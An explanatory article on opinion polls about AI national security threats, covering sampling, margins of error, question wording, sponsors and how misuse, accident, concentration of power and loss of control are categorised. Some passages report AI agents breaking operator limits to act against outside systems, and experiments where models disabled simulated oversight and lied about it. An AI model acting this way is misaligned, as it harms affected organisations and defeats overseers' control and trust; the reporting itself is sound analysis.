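# Polls on the national security threats from AI: misuse, accidents and concentration of power

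## What these polls measure and who runs them

Polls about AI and national security ask people which dangers from AI worry them most. In September 2026, for example, Quinnipiac University in Connecticut asked American adults whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction) doing the harm. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent chose the humans, 33 percent chose the agents and 12 percent offered no opinion.

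This figure shows which of two fears weighed more with Americans that month, and by how much. Polling the public cannot settle how likely either harm is or how bad it would be. The figure also leaves out much of what people felt, since someone who chose the humans may be nearly as afraid of the agents. The question was about harm to humanity at large, so citing it in an argument about defence policy stretches it a little.

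Most surveys in this field cover one or more of three threats. Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes using AI. Accidental harm is harm that no human intended, caused by error, failure or a system acting outside its instructions. Concentration of power means that AI lets a few people, companies or governments gain control that others can no longer check. The Quinnipiac question compared misuse with one kind of accidental harm and left out concentration of power.

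Polls of experts, like polls of the public, measure opinions about the danger rather than the danger itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked 272 AI specialists how likely various risks were to end in catastrophe by 2030, for instance in more than a million deaths. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average answer was 21.5 percent. The researchers caution that such averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

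*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. It starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1976 argument that many conflicts arise from how decision-makers perceive their situation, even when the situation itself gave no cause for conflict. If officials overrate AI in one field and dismiss it in another, they will rely on it too much in the first and neglect it in the second. On that reasoning, practitioners' beliefs are worth measuring because they are evidence about what governments may do, though not about AI itself.

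### Kinds of sample

How well a poll's results represent people who didn't answer depends on how the pollster found those who did. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being contacted. Quinnipiac's live interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, both listed and unlisted, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*. Other organisations write to randomly chosen home addresses and invite the residents to join a standing panel that answers surveys online.

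Neither method produces a perfectly representative sample, because many people ignore the call or the letter. The pollster knows the chance of selecting an address but not the chance that the person living there will join, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Pollsters partly correct for this by weighting, which counts answers from underrepresented groups more heavily and answers from overrepresented groups less. AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, weights by age, gender, region, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election, according to its *July 2026 Methodology* (2026).

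An opt-in panel is an online pool of volunteers who signed up through advertisements, reward sites or survey companies. Polling these panels is quick, and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in two days for its *AI Toplines* (2026). Pollsters weight these samples too, but the respondents are not randomly selected.

Pew tested how much the sampling method matters. In the summer of 2021 it gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults, about 5,000 from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly from federal surveys and records. The probability panels missed the benchmarks by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Pew traced much of the larger error to "bogus respondents", who say yes to nearly anything. In the opt-in samples, 8 percent of adults answered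 yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent in the probability panels.

An error of six points would not reverse a 19-point lead like the one in the Quinnipiac result, but it could easily account for a small difference between two threats. Pew's test is also hard to apply to AI because no census records how many Americans fear it, so nobody can check the answers to a threat question against the true figure. People who agree with everything would presumably report concern about every threat, which would raise all the figures together.

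Random selection has its critics. Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in the question, cites an analysis by Enns and Rothschild of 355 surveys of likely voters from the last two months before the 2020 US election. The probability-based surveys had an average raw error of 6 percent, larger than that of the non-probability surveys, and all 81 overestimated Joe Biden's share. If people who refuse to talk to pollsters differ from those who agree, weighting by age and education may not correct for the difference. Pew concedes that recent election polls are an exception to its rule. Opt-in polls can be right, but the grounds for trusting them are different. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues observe in a review of the debate that statistical theory justifies trusting a probability sample because of how the survey is designed, while any inference from a non-probability sample depends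 entirely on a model.

The 111 practitioners in the IST survey are a convenience sample, recruited through contacts and referrals, so they do not statistically represent any population. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues looked for people in the United States with relevant policy or professional expertise, and they acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who already see AI as an important policy issue. Weighting would do little to correct this, because there is no census of the national security profession to weight towards.

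A Delphi study is a survey of experts in several rounds. The researchers collect ratings and reasons, show each expert the others' anonymous answers, and let everyone revise. Saeri and colleagues ran three such rounds in late 2025. Anonymity is meant to stop well-known names from swaying the rest, and the repetition clears up disagreements caused only by a misread definition. However, the final answers are no longer independent of one another. Extra rounds also don't make a panel representative if it began with too many people of one outlook.

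### The margin of error

Because chance decides who enters a probability sample, a pollster can calculate how far chance alone is likely to have moved the result. For a proportion, the usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share who gave an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. If the pollster drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would land within that distance of the figure for the whole population.

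The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 American adults about AI in June and July 2026 and reported a margin of error of 3.48 percentage points. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25/1,320), or about 2.7 points. The 0.25 is p(1 − p) when p, the share of people giving an answer, is one half. That share produces the widest margin, which is the one pollsters normally report. Annenberg's margin is larger because it includes the design effect, a correction for the precision that a sample loses through weighting and other departures from a simple random draw. Annenberg puts the design effect at 1.67, and the margin grows by the square root of that number, about 1.29, which brings 2.7 up to 3.48. A pollster who reports a margin of 2.7 points for a poll of 1,300 people has probably left this correction out.

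The May Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) of 1,316 adults has a margin of error of 3.4 points, including the design effect. That margin applies to each answer separately. The margin for the gap between two answers to the same question is wider, about 6 points when the answers are at 52 and 33 percent. If the September sample was similarly precise, sampling error cannot explain a 19-point lead.

Each increase in sample size reduces the margin of error by less. Going from 1,000 respondents to 2,000 reduces it by only about a point, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. Small subgroups have much larger margins. For a subgroup of 200 within a national sample, the margin is 6.9 points even before any design effect.

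The margin-of-error formula does not apply to a convenience sample. In the IST survey, 72 percent of 111 practitioners placed misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. The formula gives a margin of 8.4 points for that result, but it describes how results would vary across repeated random draws, and IST made no random draw. The error that matters comes from who the researchers knew and who agreed to take part. Its size is unknown, and recruiting a thousand people through the same circles would not reduce it, because they would share the same tilt. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sensibly call their quantitative analysis "primarily descriptive".

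Sponsors of opt-in polls often report a margin of sampling error, although AAPOR calls such a margin "misleading" for opt-in samples, as the pollster Langer (2026) noted at the association's own conference. AIPI, for example, attaches a margin of 4.2 percentage points to its survey of 1,007 web-panel respondents. Some firms instead publish a credibility interval, which looks the same but rests on modelling assumptions that AAPOR regards as hard to validate. Ranges in expert studies also need careful reading. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9 to 26.4 percent around their 21.5 percent estimate, which they obtained by resampling their own panel's answers. The range shows how much the average depends on the particular mix of panellists, but it doesn't measure what experts outside the panel believe.

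Even for a perfect random sample, the margin of error covers only sampling error. A badly worded question can distort the results more than a small sample can, and no formula measures that distortion.

### Question formats

In a rating question, respondents rate each threat separately. Quinnipiac, for example, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Because respondents can be very concerned about every item, ratings measure the general level of alarm better than they measure priorities. In a forced choice, like the question about humans and agents, respondents must pick one threat over another. Their answers show priorities but not the level of concern, since someone terrified of both threats may give the same answer as someone barely troubled by either.

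In a top-three ranking, the respondent picks three threats from a list and puts them in order. Because each person contributes up to three picks, the percentages can add up to 300. For example, 72 percent of the IST respondents put adversarial misuse in their top three, but not all of them necessarily think it the greatest threat. A longer list also spreads the picks over more options, so when Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to choose three concerns out of 24, the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8 percent.

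Open questions let people answer in their own words, which makes the answers slower to analyse but more informative than a ticked box. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers frequently worried about misuse, but few described a specific case, and it was often unclear who they thought would do what to whom. Someone who ticks "misuse" on a list may be just as vague, but the pollster couldn't tell that from the answer.

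Expert surveys often ask for a probability too, which is easy to confuse with a share of respondents. The IST practitioners estimated the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and their median answer was 33 percent. The summary on the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page reports instead that 33 percent of respondents "expected that scenario to occur". A median of 33 percent means that half the respondents put the chance at a third or higher; it does not give the share who thought the event would happen.

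### Sponsors

Universities such as Quinnipiac run polls under their own names. News organisations commission polls for their reporting. Two examples from September 2026 are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Think tanks either run their own polls, as IST did, or work with a polling company, as the Special Competitive Studies Project did with Gallup for *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall). Advocacy groups such as AIPI commission polls on the issues they campaign on.

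A sponsor with a cause decides which questions people are asked and which results reach the press, even if it doesn't distort the answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, commissioned the firm Morning Consult to survey 2,200 adults in March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Shortly before ARI (2026) published the results, its vice president of policy signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's conduct. Outside organisations also fund some polls. The IST survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but the researchers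 say it did not influence the analysis.

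## Telling misuse, accident and concentration of power apart

A poll can rank misuse, accidental harm and concentration of power only if respondents can tell them apart, which is hard because the categories overlap. Misuse and accidental harm describe how a harm begins, while concentration of power describes an outcome that can result from misuse, carelessness or ordinary business competition. Someone who fears that a dictator will use AI to stay in office for life could pick either misuse or concentration of power. Researchers have drawn up several lists of AI risks since 2019, and a pollster who uses one also adopts its way of handling this overlap.

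### The lists behind the polls

In 2019, people usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a Lawfare essay, that this division leaves out too much. They used "misuse" to mean people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, as with audio or video faked to disrupt politics. They used "accidents" to mean harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Both categories focus policymakers on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies that change one agent's conduct, such as keeping the technology from a malicious person or making an engineer more careful.

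Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations, changing one agent would do little to reduce the danger. They gave the example of the First World War. On one reading of its origins, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but nobody misused the trains, and they ran as their builders intended. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If better data processing let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if it wanted no war and no AI system took part in the fighting.

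Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this way of looking at risk a structural perspective. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, warns against treating it as a third category next to misuse and accidents. Structure here means the incentives that push even competent and well-meaning people towards harmful choices, and one can look for such incentives behind any risk. For instance, pressure to publish may lead to the spread of a language model that somebody then misuses to produce misinformation. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Pollsters should likewise keep "structural risk" off the list of answers, since a respondent could tick it alongside almost anything.

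The 2019 Lawfare essay has no separate group for concentration of power. The closest it comes is a remark that AI could produce monopolies if it favours big companies. Later lists have put the topic in various places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which arise from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. The systemic group has sections on jobs and human autonomy but none on concentration of power, although India's technology minister mentions the subject in a foreword. A poll question based on these three groups would therefore omit concentration of power unless the third group were replaced. Officials in Brussels may also read a question about systemic risk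 differently from other respondents, because the European Union's AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

Slattery and colleagues (2024) compiled a far longer list in *The AI risk repository*, with 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They sorted most of these into 24 domains, which Saeri and colleagues then used for their MIT expert study. The domain for power centralization is called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and also covers growing inequality, so an expert who worries about the gap between rich and poor could rate it highly without fearing tyranny. Competition between developers or states, which is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, is a separate domain.

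Other lists sort risks by several principles at once. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked experts and American voters about 18 scenarios in seven classes: economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential. Misuse and accident are kinds of cause, economic and environmental describe what is damaged, and existential describes how bad the damage is. A terrorist attack that ended civilisation with an AI-designed weapon would therefore belong in at least two classes, misuse and existential. The respondents' ratings didn't follow the seven classes. When the researchers grouped the scenarios that people rated alike for impact, four clusters appeared among both experts and voters, and one of them combined authoritarianism with war between great powers.

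Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, goes further and divides misuse itself into two kinds in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists five things a national security adviser should fear from it, two of which are kinds of misuse. "Misuse for destruction" comes mainly from individuals and small groups, such as terrorists. "Misuse for seizing power" comes mainly from large, established actors, such as governments, and he thinks it probably deserves substantially more worry. The other three are autonomy risks (AI systems themselves turning against people), economic disruption, and indirect effects.

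Amodei's split complicates a three-way list of misuse, accidents and concentration of power. Under his headings, the terrorist and the dictator both misuse AI, but for different ends. If a poll offers misuse and concentration of power as rival answers, the dictator belongs under both, and the result will depend on which label respondents associate with him. Replacing "concentration of power" with "misuse for seizing power" would remove this overlap, but it would also leave out what Amodei calls "economic concentration of power", which he discusses under economic disruption. He describes fortunes so large that a few people in effect control government policy, while ordinary citizens lose the leverage they had when the economy needed their work. This could happen without anyone misusing AI.

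### Three questions for sorting a threat

Most threats can be sorted by asking whether a human intended the harm, whether the harm is an event or a lasting change in who holds control, and who gains from it.

| Did a human intend the harm? | Event or lasting shift in control? | Who gains? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Event | The attacker, or nobody | Misuse |
| No | Event | Nobody, as a rule | Accidental harm |
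| Yes | Lasting shift | A few people, a company or a government | Misuse and concentration of power |
| No | Lasting shift | A few people, a company or a government | Concentration of power |
| No | Lasting shift | No human | Loss of control |

Slattery and colleagues use a different test, which classifies a risk by who or what caused it (entity), whether it was caused on purpose (intent), and whether it arose before or after a system's release (timing). Both tests include the question about intent. Cause and timing help a company decide when to check its product, but they don't show whether power has changed hands, so a poll on these three threats needs the other two questions. Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, and for 136 of the rest the source gave too little information to judge cause, intent or timing. If trained coders can't tell from a written description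 whether anyone meant the harm, a poll respondent with a one-line answer option won't do better.

Intent is also a matter of degree. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrowed a legal scale that starts with plain intent. The next level is oblique intent, where a person knows that harm will follow but has a different aim. A reckless person knows there is a chance of harm, and a negligent person should have known. The harm is an accident in the strict sense only if nobody could have been expected to know.

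The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 falls between the ends of the scale. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a simple technical failure. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The forum post classified the crash as an accident that also had structural causes. The commenter objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe, which would put the crash nearer to recklessness.

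Nobody at Uber wanted a death, though, so if misuse means harm that somebody causes on purpose, the crash was accidental. That definition seems right for a poll, because respondents can understand "on purpose" without legal training. But "accidental" will then cover much blameworthy conduct, and some respondents will resist the word for that reason.

A coup is an event that produces a lasting shift in control, so separating events from shifts requires a rule. A cyberattack on a power grid is over when engineers have restored the supply, however much damage it did. A shift in control is lasting when the people affected cannot reverse it by the usual means, such as an election, a court case or a strike. Such a shift is a concentration of power if some humans end up in charge of the others, and a loss of control if no humans are in charge.

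### Four hard cases

If someone uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon and then releases it, this is misuse by every criterion, because the person intends the harm, the attack is an event, and any gain goes to the attacker. Amodei explains that, until now, people with the skill to make such a weapon have usually had a career and a great deal to lose, while people with the motive have usually lacked the skill. An AI system that walked an untrained person through the work would let people with the motive make one.

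The case looks less simple if the developer is also at fault. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. A company that left out the safeguards would not intend an attack, but it would have been reckless or negligent, so the deaths would result from both the attacker's malice and the company's carelessness. On the intent question, a respondent who mostly blames the company should still choose misuse, because the attacker's purpose is enough, but a question that mentions only "malicious actors" does not make this clear.

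Saeri and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with two of their 24 domains, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Weapons and cyberattacks covers harm that requires a human to deliberately use AI as a weapon, for example to write malware or design a bioweapon. Dangerous capabilities covers the danger in what the system is able to do, where harm could come about through misuse, an accident or a system pursuing the wrong goals. A system that helps to make a bioweapon fits both descriptions, and the researchers accept that it plausibly belongs in both domains. Slattery and colleagues had put each risk in the single domain that suited it best, without claiming that the domains exclude each other.

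So the overlap is deliberate, and it means the experts' probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities shouldn't be added to their probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, since some experts will have had the same pandemic in mind for both. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues note that they never asked for the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen, and that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

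An AI agent that leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's systems is harder to classify. In July and August 2026, several advanced models broke through the limits their operators had set and acted against real systems, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe in their IST report. At Anthropic this happened during cybersecurity evaluations, where testers want a model to show its hacking ability, but not against outside organisations. No human intended the harm, it was an event, and nobody gained from it, so by the three questions it counts as accidental harm.

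Two things could change that verdict. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what the test instructions said, because a model that ignores a clear limit is a different problem from a model that follows a badly written order. Both would be accidents, but respondents who fear disobedient machines have only the first in mind. The other is the victim's point of view. The organisation that the agent entered has suffered a break-in, and has to clean up and worry about stolen data just as if a criminal had done it. If a poll offers "AI-enabled cyberattacks" as an answer without saying who attacks, people who have read about these incidents may well choose it, and the pollster may then count them as worried about misuse.

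A government that uses AI to watch its citizens and punish those who disagree with it is both misusing AI and concentrating power, because it harms the dissidents on purpose and gains lasting control. Some respondents will still hesitate to call this misuse, because the government may be acting legally. Amodei, for example, thinks it would probably not be unconstitutional for the US government to record all conversations held in public places. In the past no agency could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and build up a picture of each citizen's loyalties. Whether this counts as misuse depends on the definition in the question. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's phrase, unethical use, includes it. "Malicious use", the phrase in the International AI Safety Report, fits less well, since the officials may sincerely believe that they are keeping order.

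Respondents who worry about concentration of power may also differ over who they fear will gain it. Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party seizing power with AI, followed by democracies with strong AI industries, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and finally AI companies, one of which he runs. Two Americans could both choose "concentration of power" and mean nearly opposite things, if one fears the Chinese government and the other fears their own. A question that doesn't specify who gains power would count their answers together.

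The last case is an unintended war that starts because AI has sped up military decisions until people no longer have time to think. The war is an event and nobody gains from it, so the three questions again lead to accidental harm. The label fits badly, because every system may have worked as its designers intended and every commander may have followed orders. Like the railway timetable, this is the sort of risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought neither misuse nor accident could describe. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Each side could reason this way, and both would end up with weapons that neither trusts.

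Even the question of intent is hard to answer for an accidental war, because each side means to harm the other once fighting starts, though nobody intended the war as a whole. The practical solution is to leave this case out of the three categories and ask about it directly, in words such as "AI speeding up military decisions so much that a war starts by mistake". Practitioners in the IST survey ranked a similar option, AI "accelerating decision cycles beyond human command", first among military risks.

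### Sorting the practitioners' four threats

The same IST survey asked about threats to national security in general. The four that practitioners chose most often were adversarial misuse, automated disinformation and narrative manipulation, cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems, and humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. These four are a good test of the categories because nobody designed them to fit.

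Adversarial misuse seems the easiest to classify because an adversary intends the harm, but the word "adversarial" limits the category to enemies. Respondents who have mostly worked for the US government might not count a US agency's use of AI against American citizens. The phrase can also cover more than misuse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents worried specifically that adversarial AI could erode American technological superiority. Losing a lead to a rival is a lasting shift in who holds power, and it could happen without an attack if the rival builds better systems. In that case, there may be no misuse at all.

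Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation is usually misuse as well. "Disinformation" ordinarily implies an intention to deceive, and the MIT study accordingly has one domain for disinformation and influence and another for false information that AI systems spread inadvertently. A foreign state's propaganda campaign is therefore adversarial misuse, so the two most popular threats in the IST list overlap. If a government aims the propaganda at its own population, the threat is also concentration of power. Amodei lists AI propaganda among the tools for seizing power, and imagines a personal AI agent that gets to know a user over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. "Narrative manipulation" is a vaguer term than "disinformation". Bengio and colleagues note that experts disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and that AI products built to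 keep users engaged can reinforce harmful beliefs without anybody planning it.

The three questions don't work for cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems, because a vulnerability is a weakness that may not have caused any harm yet. Normally nobody intended it. It leads to misuse if a spy exploits it to steal secrets, or to an accident if it makes a system fail without any attacker. Until one of these things happens, there is no event and nobody has gained. Because this threat fits no single category, a pollster who wants to count it under one has to rewrite it, for example as "enemies hacking into the military's AI systems".

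Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems is hard to classify for a different reason. Nobody intends the harm and the shift is lasting, so the category depends on who ends up in control. If the companies that own the systems make the decisions, it is concentration of power. If no human is in charge, it is loss of control by gradual handover. The phrase could mean either, and many respondents may not have decided which they meant. Accidental harm is a poor fit, since nothing has to break down. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes how competent people with no bad intentions could hand over one decision after another because that is the only way to remain economically and militarily competitive. The post concludes that this involves neither misuse nor accident.

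Of the four threats on the IST list, only adversarial misuse falls mainly in one category, and even that one partly overlaps with others. So nobody can add up the answers by category to report how many practitioners fear misuse and how many fear accidents. The list's wording does have an advantage, since practitioners recognise these phrases from their work, and pure categories might have seemed academic to them.

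### Is loss of control a kind of accident?

Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside ordinary reliability problems such as invented facts and faulty code. A good argument for this is that an AI system can acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions through mistakes in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong lesson by accident. If a far more capable system learned a wrong lesson about something more important and then resisted correction, the cause would be the same kind of mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of accidents, harm from systems behaving in unintended ways, covers that case too.

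Others see a threat that differs in kind from an accident. Amodei gives autonomy risks their own heading and asks whether his imaginary country is hostile, a question that suits an enemy better than a malfunction. Laboratory results give this view some support. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Whatever goes on inside such a system, guarding against it takes some of the defences used against a spy, because it may behave differently when it detects a test.

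Bengio and colleagues point to two further weaknesses in the malfunction label. It would be misuse, not malfunction, if someone designed or instructed an AI system to undermine human control, whether from malice or from a belief that humans should have less control. They also distinguish active loss of control, their main subject, from a passive form in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that human control declines. They partly discuss the passive form under human autonomy, in the systemic group, so loss of control falls under all three of their groups.

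People also disagree about whether "accident" implies blame. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk ("x-risk") on the forum LessWrong, summarised its complaint. Much of the danger may come from negligent but unintended events, which fall somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that when a company releases a product, "accident" sounds to him like an accusation, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He agreed that in other situations the word suggests nobody is to blame. If specialists understand the word so differently, the public is unlikely to be more consistent, and a respondent who thinks AI companies are gambling with everyone's safety may refuse to call the outcome an accident.

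The case for listing loss of control separately from accidents in a poll is stronger than the case for combining them. An accident in the everyday sense is an event that people survive, investigate and try to prevent next time. Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If one option covers both, pollsters can't tell respondents who pictured a crashed drone from those who pictured the end of human government. The drawback of separating them is that incidents like those of summer 2026 could fit either option, since the agents acted outside human direction, but only for a time.

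A single poll option for loss of control may still not be enough. A system suddenly breaking free and a slow handover of decisions need different wording, because someone may find the slow version plausible and the sudden one absurd. In the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads IST, write that the people closest to the technology cannot agree on what form a loss of control would take, or on whether it would be visible before it mattered.

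## Surveying national security practitioners and AI experts

The IST survey of national security practitioners and the MIT-led Delphi study of AI specialists asked similar questions within a year of each other. The use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks came first in both. The AI specialists placed concentration of power second among 24 risks, but it doesn't appear among the practitioners' leading threats.

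### Who answered the IST survey

IST sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found them by snowball sampling, first through contacts and then through those contacts' referrals. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. IST offered $150 to everyone who finished it. Sixteen people answered in an interview, and the rest answered online.

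Eighty-seven percent of respondents worked or had worked for the US government. Those with government experience had a median of ten years' service, and nearly a quarter had 20 years or more. Almost half had worked at the Pentagon, and a third in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

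At the survey's launch event, co-author Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said that her organisation had found national security practitioners and policymakers very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The results are worth taking seriously despite the small sample, because there are usually no figures for serving officials at all.

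Most respondents worked on AI, so the sample is not the cross-section of the US national security establishment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call it. Of the respondents, 93 percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI in their jobs. More than half named technology or technology policy as their area of expertise, compared with 16 percent for intelligence. An infantry colonel or a Russia analyst with no interest in AI might rank the threats differently or not consider AI much of a threat.

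### What the practitioners feared

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked respondents to rank their top three threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, for which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the examples of AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons, was chosen by 72 percent, and automated disinformation and narrative manipulation by 51 percent. Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems tied with humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, at 39 percent each. Only 6 percent chose AI's power of inference, its ability to work out sensitive information from open sources, according to the press release for the survey, IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

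Concentration of power does not appear as an option in IST's written findings, so it is unclear whether respondents could choose it. If they could, fewer than 39 percent did. The five known shares add up to 207 of a possible 300 percentage points, so all the other options together drew at most 93.

Misuse was not the top concern in every field. Forty-two respondents, mostly defence and weapons experts, answered an optional set of questions about nuclear weapons. When they ranked the risks that AI brings to nuclear systems, 62 percent put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share chose automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) under time pressure. In their written answers, they most feared that a nuclear weapon would be used by mistake, for example after a false warning during a crisis. On military uses of AI in general, 62 percent of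 respondents placed AI speeding up decisions beyond human command in their top three.

The 25 respondents who answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons feared instead that AI would lower the barrier for attackers faster than defences could improve. The difference makes sense because terrorists lack biological weapons, and AI might help them get some. But the nuclear powers already have their weapons and have kept them under control, so AI mainly adds a new way to make an error. Some respondents to the nuclear questions also mentioned spoofed data, which an enemy could plant on purpose, so their worries weren't only about accidents. A poll that asks practitioners only about "national security" averages over fields with different worries, and the examples in the question influence which field respondents think of.

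The ranking also looks odd beside the estimates of loss of control. The median estimate was a 33 percent chance that, within ten years, AI would be operating beyond human control with no way to regain it. Yet only 39 percent of respondents put the nearest item on the list of threats, ceding agency to AI, in their top three. One reason may be that this item describes only gradual loss of control. Another is that many respondents don't seem to equate losing control with mass death. When IST asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, 60 percent put it below 5 percent.

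Respondents were also deeply split. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 percent, and answers bunched towards both ends. Mauro records that Tkeshelashvili, speaking at the launch event, described the respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Some were, but the group as a whole was not, since its median estimate was one in three.

### Dependence on industry

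Respondents did raise a form of concentrated power in their open-ended answers. IST asked them to name the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Many wrote that the government lacks the technical staff to assess AI systems and so depends on the companies that sell them. One warned that companies could use this dependence to shape policy "in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". Others complained that the government was paying exorbitant prices to a few large firms. Several expected a new "Manhattan Project" for AI to make the government rely even more on those firms, and preferred public-private information sharing.

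Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this a risk of policy capture and attribute it to missing expertise. It could equally count as concentration of power, since a few companies would gain influence over the state that the state cannot check. Language models helped to identify the recurring themes in the answers, and members of the research team checked them against the full text. The open questions were optional, and IST gives no count beyond "many". The worry about industry therefore can't be ranked against the listed threats, such as ceding agency, which 39 percent chose. Still, the answers show that a list of threats can miss a concern that respondents hold.

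### How IST presented the results

The project began in October 2025 as a partnership with the Future of Life Institute. The Institute for Security and Technology's announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), already listed "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among the project's subjects. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take sole responsibility for the analysis, and nothing suggests that the funder altered any answers, but the choice of what to emphasise deserves more scrutiny.

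The press release opens with the claim that a majority of national security experts see the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. That majority is 34 of the 56 respondents who gave definite answers to both questions (61 percent), out of 111 respondents in all. Those left out include the 24 percent of all respondents who felt too uncertain to name an acceptable risk. Nine of the 34 chose the same band for the risk and for their limit. The bands were wide, for instance from one to five percent, so some of the nine may think the risk is below their limit. IST can support the narrower claim that 25 of the 56 clearly put the risk above their limit, while 22 clearly put it below.

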